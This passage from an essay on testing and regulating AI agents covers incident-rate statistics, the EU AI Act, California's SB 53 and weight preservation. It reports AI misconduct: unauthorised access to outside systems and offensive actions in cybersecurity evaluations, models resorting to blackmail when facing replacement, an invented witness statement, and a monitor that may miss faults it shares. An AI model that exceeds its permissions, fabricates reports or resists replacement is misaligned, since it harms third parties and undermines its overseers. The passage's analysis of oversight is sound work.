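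Anthropic had good reason to look beyond the run that sent the tip. A model's weights determine how likely each possible next word is in a given context, and the software then usually picks one partly at random. Two runs with the same weights and the same context can therefore turn out differently. But a false report from one run is still much stronger evidence about the next run than a human clerk's false report, which is weak evidence about the clerk at the next desk, because the same weights produce both runs.

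Suppose testers review 10,000 runs of Tally under the same instructions and find one in which it paid the wrong supplier. The simplest estimate is that this would happen about 100 times in a million similar runs. Because that estimate is based on one fault, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 3 to about 560 in a million. Even if the testers had found no faults, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 300 in a million.

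The estimate also depends on which runs count as similar. Suppose only 20 of the 10,000 runs involved two suppliers with nearly the same name, and the fault occurred in one of those 20. The rate for such orders would then be about 1 in 20. If the chain moved Tally to a region full of mills with similar names, a million runs might produce 50,000 wrong payments instead of 100. The test would be almost useless for predicting how Tally behaves in a setting where it doesn't pay anyone, such as answering questions at a trade fair.

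Two sets of cybersecurity tests show how much real rates can vary. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six runs out of 141,006, or about 43 in a million. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so they were hardly independent.

When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 per cent, nearly 5,000 times the rate in the July count. The two figures come from different tasks and models, and the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so neither rate would have been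 a useful prediction of the other.

The institute's other 34 runs used the same weights on the same kind of task, and any of them might have gone wrong on another attempt, so it would be a mistake to regard them as the work of well-behaved agents. If each run had a 21 per cent chance of a fault, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had about a 31 per cent chance of seeing no fault.

Anthropic used this kind of reasoning to decide where to search. It found a fourth incident in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. However, Claude may fail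 to recognise a fault in Claude's transcripts if it shares that fault.

Good results also transfer poorly between settings. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has received full marks on Anthropic's test of agentic misalignment, in which earlier models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Haiku 4.5 nevertheless invented a witness's statement. These results are compatible because avoiding blackmail in a test doesn't ensure that a model will be careful with a web form.

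Anthropic considers the misbehaviour in its cybersecurity incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about a different setting and needs separate evidence. Anthropic tested one difference between the settings by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

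### When a change ends an approval

A test result also becomes less useful when someone changes the system, so any rule that requires approval has to specify when the approval ends. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does this for *high-risk* systems, which include those used to choose between job applicants. The provider has to assess such a system against requirements that include accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. For most uses, including hiring, the provider does this assessment itself.

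A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. It is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or changes its intended purpose.

- If the provider installs a new model every quarter, and it planned and assessed these changes in advance, the assessment remains valid.
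- If the provider installs an unplanned model that makes the rankings less accurate, it may need a new assessment.
- If an employee rewrites the instructions so that the agent decides which current staff to dismiss, its intended purpose has changed, although its weights have not.

In the third case, the chain could become the provider under the law, because a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties.

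The test suits agents fairly well because it concerns the effect of a change rather than which part changed, so a new paragraph of instructions can count even though a new model may not. It also compares the system with the one the provider originally assessed. This should help when an agent changes gradually, since each version might look acceptable beside the one before.

Two weaknesses remain. A provider can describe its planned changes so broadly that few later ones seem unforeseen. The Act also exempts changes that the provider determined in advance for a system that keeps learning, but nobody can list beforehand everything an agent might write in its memory. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

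The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which developers train for many uses and other companies adapt. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold for when a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one. The modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁵. If the company can't find out the original figure, the guidelines supply a substitute. The developer's own later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle under the guidelines, however much computing power it uses.

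Whether a model counts as new can therefore depend on who did the training. The threshold is easy to apply and spares small companies that make minor adjustments, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Training a small model on Kaplan's harmful medical advice, for instance, changed its behaviour markedly and surely used far less than a third of the original computing power. The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

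California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. A model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations therefore crosses the threshold if its developer adds another 0.2 × 10²⁶.

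SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but it does not define "substantially modified". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 therefore regulates weights and the companies that train them, and a customer does not create a new frontier model by giving an existing one new instructions, a memory and a payment card.

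The threshold does not directly measure what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can produce capable models with less computing power, and some of these may fall below the threshold. SB 53 also requires developers to report *critical safety incidents*, but these mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic risk. The false tip would not have qualified as one even if Haiku 4.5 had been a frontier model.

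### Preserving a model's weights

Anthropic also treated the weights as the unit in November 2025, when it promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of those it uses extensively internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model expresses about later models. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave broadly neutral answers about its retirement and asked for more support for users who had grown attached to particular models.

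Anthropic gave several reasons: some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users value a particular model, researchers may want to study older models, and models might have interests of their own. The first reason is consistent with Palisade's shutdown experiments.

Whether preserving a model's weights preserves the agent depends on what an agent is. If the interlocutor is a thread, as Chalmers argues, the weights alone don't preserve it. If the bakery chain deleted Tally's notes and instructions, the developer could restore March's weights and the agent would still know nothing about the mill. The interview has a similar problem, since one thread answers for weights that also run millions of others. A different opening question might produce different preferences.

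Preserved weights are very useful to investigators, though, because rerunning an old decision requires the same version of the model. Without the old weights, the chain could test payment-1's purchase decision only on a successor, which might make different mistakes. Anthropic did not promise to preserve its customers' memories, instructions or tools, so each operator would have to keep those itself.

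### Weights, configurations and operators

A regulator could attach its approval to the weights, to a configuration or to the operator.

| Approval attaches to | What ends it | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training | Expensive tests, which every customer can share | Instructions, memory and tools |
| Configuration | A change to any listed part | New tests for each operator and each change | Untested situations and parts left off the list |
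| Operator | A failed inspection or a serious breach | Inspections and record-keeping, which weigh most on small firms | How a particular agent behaves, and operators nobody can find |

Approving a model's weights costs each user little. If a full assessment costs €500,000 and 5,000 companies use the model, each company's share is €100. The weights are also the best place to catch a fault that appears in many settings, because one correction can protect everybody who moves to the new version. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes safety tests of this kind, including tests in agentic settings. But no developer can test every set of instructions its customers will write, and even Anthropic's staff gave Haiku 4.5 instructions that did not rule out submitting forms.

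Testing the whole configuration comes closer to testing what will run. An evaluator who tried Haiku 4.5 with those instructions on a hundred pages with forms might well have found the problem before July. But configurations change often. Suppose the chain edits Tally's instructions every week and replaces its model four times a year. If each change requires a new €2,000 test, the chain will pay €112,000 a year for 56 tests. It may then stop making useful corrections, or make them without telling anyone. Covering changes to memory would require even more tests, because memory can change after every order.

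Approving the operator avoids most of that expense. An inspector would check whether the chain keeps logs, tests changes before using them, can stop its agents quickly and reports accidents promptly. This rule best addresses the police's complaint about the false tip. An inspection could not have established that Haiku 4.5 would invent a witness, but with a requirement to review logs every week, Anthropic could have noticed in about seven days instead of 72. But a well-run company can still install an agent with a serious fault. Licensing would also miss people like MJ Rathbun's operator, who could run an agent anonymously without applying for a license.

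An operator's own account of its procedures may not be enough either. Conrad Stosz of the oversight lab Transluce welcomed Anthropic's disclosure of the October incidents but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". Outsiders knew of the false tip only because Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found.

A regulator could combine these rules. It could require the developer to test its weights once, require the operator to keep records and report incidents whatever it runs, and require new tests of the configuration only after changes that are likely to matter. Tally might keep its approval when an employee changes its tone or adds a supplier's address, and lose it when the chain changes the model, gives it a new tool or raises its spending limit. Small edits could still add up, so the chain would also repeat the original tests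 on a fixed date. Someone outside the chain should decide which changes count as minor, since the chain saves €2,000 each time it calls a change minor.
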